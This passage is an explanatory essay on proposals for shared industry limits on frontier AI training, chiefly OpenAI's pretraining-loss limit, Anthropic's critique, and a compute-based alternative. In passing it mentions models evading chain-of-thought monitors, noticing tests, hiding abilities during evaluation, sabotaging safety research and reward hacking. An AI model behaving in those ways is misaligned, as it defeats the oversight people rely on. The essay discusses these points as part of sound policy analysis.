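The Seoul text did little to change the incentives in the payoff table. Each company chose its own thresholds, so two companies could keep the promise and still stop at very different points. No company's duty depended on what the others did, and nobody was responsible for declaring a breach. Anthropic had signed the sentence about not developing a model at all, but less than two years later its own policy no longer contained an unconditional promise to stop.

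### A limit on how well a model predicts text

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to slow down together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that this left open what they should measure. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss and use it to inform shared safety standards.

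Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training a language model. The model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has never seen. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the overall loss is the average across all tokens. For example, if it gave three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. It conveys the same information, so people use the two words almost interchangeably.

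OpenAI has tracked this number privately since at least 2019. For GPT-3.5 and later models, it uses some of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column here converts each loss into a typical probability for the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Point on the scale | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
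|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The window in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The differences look small, but a model needs a lot of knowledge to predict code slightly better. Models already score so highly on some tests that those tests can no longer measure their progress. Loss can keep falling for a long time as models get better at predicting text, although nobody knows how low it can go. A developer can also measure loss before the later stages of training, so a limit on it could stop a model before anyone has turned it into a product.

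Pachocki then proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Pachocki expects those monitors to become less reliable as loss falls, and expects models to get better at noticing when they are being tested.

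A limit on loss would stop a company from training a dangerous model as well as from releasing it. A deployment criterion leaves the company free to build the model and use it internally, where it could sabotage safety research or someone could steal it.

Pachocki has put forward a metric but has not fixed a first limit. He expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. The milestone is only an example. The developers would still have to agree on a threshold, what evidence would let them go beyond it, and who would judge that evidence.

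### How soon the window could arrive

METR analysed OpenAI's figures two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models that OpenAI had disclosed. Until early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

Going from 0.76 to the window would take about three years at the old rate, but takes five or six months at the new one. If developers spend half a year negotiating a limit of 0.70, one of them could pass it in that time, and that company would then have a strong reason to argue for 0.65.

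The steep line covers less than a year of models, so its slope could easily change again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact, because OpenAI measures loss on code and recent models train on more code than older ones did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this explanation but notes that the test set is small, as OpenAI admits, and that the company may not have corrected for the different way newer models split text into tokens.

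Cotra still welcomed the disclosure and called perplexity a natural metric for many possible limits. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. He also linked it to the White House Accords, in which developers agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. If a common limit came out of those accords, competition law might be less of an obstacle.

### What loss misses

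Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and praised OpenAI for sharing its data, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The first is that pretraining is only one stage. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and so teaches it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Pretraining loss doesn't register any of this. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out:

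| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. The same pattern holds on a smaller scale for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

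Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Developers who had set a limit based on loss would have measured very little change in those years, although the models became far more useful. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

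In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on loss would slow AI progress, using 19 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and its release date. Models with the same loss gained 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points gained by the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds elsewhere, a limit on loss would cut the speed of progress by roughly half at most.

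He isn't sure it holds elsewhere. The 19 models came from developers who were also free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, those developers would move their best researchers and most of their computers to the later stages, which would probably speed up progress there.

The third drawback Kaplan raises, after gaming, is that developers who can't improve pretraining will do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns from rewards can learn to collect them in ways its developer never intended. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

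This is a good argument against limiting pretraining alone, but it is much weaker if developers limit reinforcement learning as well. Kaplan doesn't reject limits, and says a complete system would have to deal with these drawbacks.

### Making a model look worse

A limit on loss would be easier to game than most tests, because companies would want to make a model look worse than it is, not better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token with a Z in it, so its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

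Milder versions would be harder to spot. Suppose a developer makes its model spread 10% of its probability evenly over all possible tokens. The right token then usually gets about nine-tenths of its former probability, which adds about 0.1 to the loss (−ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105). A model with a true loss of 0.68 would have a measured loss of about 0.78 and appear to be far from the window. The developer could remove the added noise whenever it used the model.

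Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think competent auditors could catch most tricks. The auditors would read the training code and data, and could briefly train the model further to see whether hidden ability comes back. Cases where a company has an honest reason for the change are harder. For example, it might start to train models to predict several tokens at once, and no longer have a number that means the same thing as before.

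In a forum discussion of the proposal, Zach Stein-Perlman called perplexity very easy to game. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, replied that most alternatives are easier to game, unless a company deliberately sabotages its score. That seems right for an ordinary research metric. But a company that has spent billions on a model and is 0.02 short of being allowed to use it has a strong reason to do so, so the limit would need auditors from the start.

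### Fair to whom

Davidmanheim's own objection is that loss per token is hard to compare between companies, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, and shorter tokens are easier to predict. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, each with a total loss of 100, but one developer splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150. Their losses per token are 0.83 and 0.67. If developers must stop when loss per token falls below 0.70, only the second must stop.

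The arithmetic is easy to fix by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Ivanov made this kind of adjustment for the 19 open-weight models. Several people at OpenAI quickly replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting the number was not hard. Davidmanheim accepts that the wording allows such an adjustment, but thinks a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why a rule must change to be fair.

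An agreement on common limits depends on trust. When a company hears a rival propose a limit, it will first work out whom the limit would stop. If the limit would stop it but not the rival, the proposal will have damaged some goodwill before anyone has discussed safety.

The larger problem is that each company measures loss on its own private code, so Anthropic's 0.70 and OpenAI's 0.70 would not mean the same thing even after adjusting for tokens. A common limit requires comparing the heights of the two companies' loss curves, but Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's view that people can compare only their shapes.

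Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one test set for everybody. The third party would need new text that no developer had trained on, and would have to keep it secret and replace it regularly, much as the hiring panel's tester collects fresh applications. The developers could then agree on a threshold that means the same for each of them. They would have to run the test on their existing models first, because the window of 0.68 to 0.70 is for OpenAI's code, and nobody knows where it falls on any other text.

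### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan wants developers to keep tracking loss and add three measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggests combining these with Amodei's idea of a waiting period after a company finishes training a new model. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. The post raises the possibility that evaluators inside the companies could check the numbers, while Pachocki's essay doesn't name an outside checker.

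The three extra measures are closer to what people fear. A limit that used them would no longer miss o3, because o3's gains show up in overall capability. The ability to evade monitoring is directly relevant to Pachocki's milestone, since a limit is meant to give monitoring time to catch up.

Capabilities are harder to measure than loss. METR's study of Anthropic showed that estimates of the speed-up from AI can vary widely, and a capability index keeps needing new tests as models reach the top scores on the old ones. A model that can evade monitoring might also hide that ability during the test. Loss is a cruder measure, but two honest testers using the same text and the same model will get the same result.

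Kaplan doesn't propose any numbers either, or a rule for combining the four measures, and that rule could matter more than the choice of measures. If developers must stop when any one measure reaches its limit, a company can't avoid stopping by moving its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. If they must stop only when all four reach their limits, a company can continue by gaming whichever measure is easiest to game. It would make sense for a first agreement to use the stricter rule with only two measures: loss on a shared test set and a capability score from an outside evaluator. Those two could be ready soonest, and each makes up for a weakness in the other.

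### Limiting the research instead

While a limit on finished models holds, researchers go on finding more efficient methods that they aren't yet allowed to use at full scale. When the limit ends, or when somebody leaks or steals the methods, models' abilities jump. Larsen and colleagues call this store of unused progress an overhang. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic made a similar point about developers using the wait to find better training methods.

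The AI Futures Project therefore prefers to limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this could work. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, recording the type of work, the user and the number of hours. It would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not withstand companies that tried hard to cheat, but estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

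This approach slows the discovery of new methods as well as the training of new models. It doesn't require anyone to measure intelligence, but people have to agree on what counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that slows progress when companies cut the work it covers, even if companies relabel their projects, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. They exempt some work because counting everything a company does would meet these criteria but punish safety research and take AI away from customers. When in doubt, they would rather count a harmless project than miss a dangerous one.

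Many cases will be doubtful. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Under a limit on loss, the arguments would be about how to calculate a number, but here they would be about the purpose of thousands of projects, and outsiders would have to read the logs to take part.

A limit on computing power also creates an overhang, because a company that moves chips to serving customers can move them back in an afternoon. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge the overhang, but argue that it makes a limit harmful only if the later burst of progress does more damage than the delay did good.

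On balance, Larsen and colleagues support the limit on loss even in its simplest form, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They also want it to restrict the search for better pretraining methods. Since Larsen helped to design the rival plan, his support counts for more than a neutral observer's would. Their main worry is that, with enough reinforcement learning, an existing pretrained model might become a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter successors despite the limit.

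Stein-Perlman is more pessimistic. He doesn't think anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, the milestone is the weakest part of Pachocki's proposal. Developers would reach the limit, find that nobody could show the milestone had been met, and come under enormous pressure to declare that it had. They should describe in advance what evidence would meet the milestone, as the hiring panel does for its test, and agree that the limit stays in place if the evidence is inconclusive.

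### Companies that don't sign

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on every limit, they would still have to decide what to do about a developer that refuses to join. If the limits apply only when every developer signs, the least careful company can block them by refusing. If they apply regardless, an outsider may overtake the signatories, and then at least one of them will probably leave.

The signatories could instead make the limit depend on how far behind the outsiders are. They might hold at a loss of 0.70 as long as the best outside model's loss on the same test is at least 0.74. At the recent pace of 0.156 a year, a gap of 0.04 equals about three months of progress. That gives the signatories a safe period to work on monitoring, and some warning before it ends.

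Critics of loss as a metric tend to overlook that anyone can measure it on an open-weight model without the developer's help, as Ivanov did. Measuring how a foreign company divides its computing power between research and customers would require that company's help. If a developer outside the agreement keeps its model private, though, the signatories would have to guess its loss from how well its products perform, and any signatory that wanted to leave would have a reason to guess low.

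Even the leading companies may not be able to agree. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman has taken OpenAI's staff through three proposals that the industry has discussed, and predicts that the company will find it hard to get all frontier developers to agree on one of them. In an interview published on 7 December, Pachocki said, "We must establish a stopping point." The public exchange between the two companies has not yet produced a number for that point.
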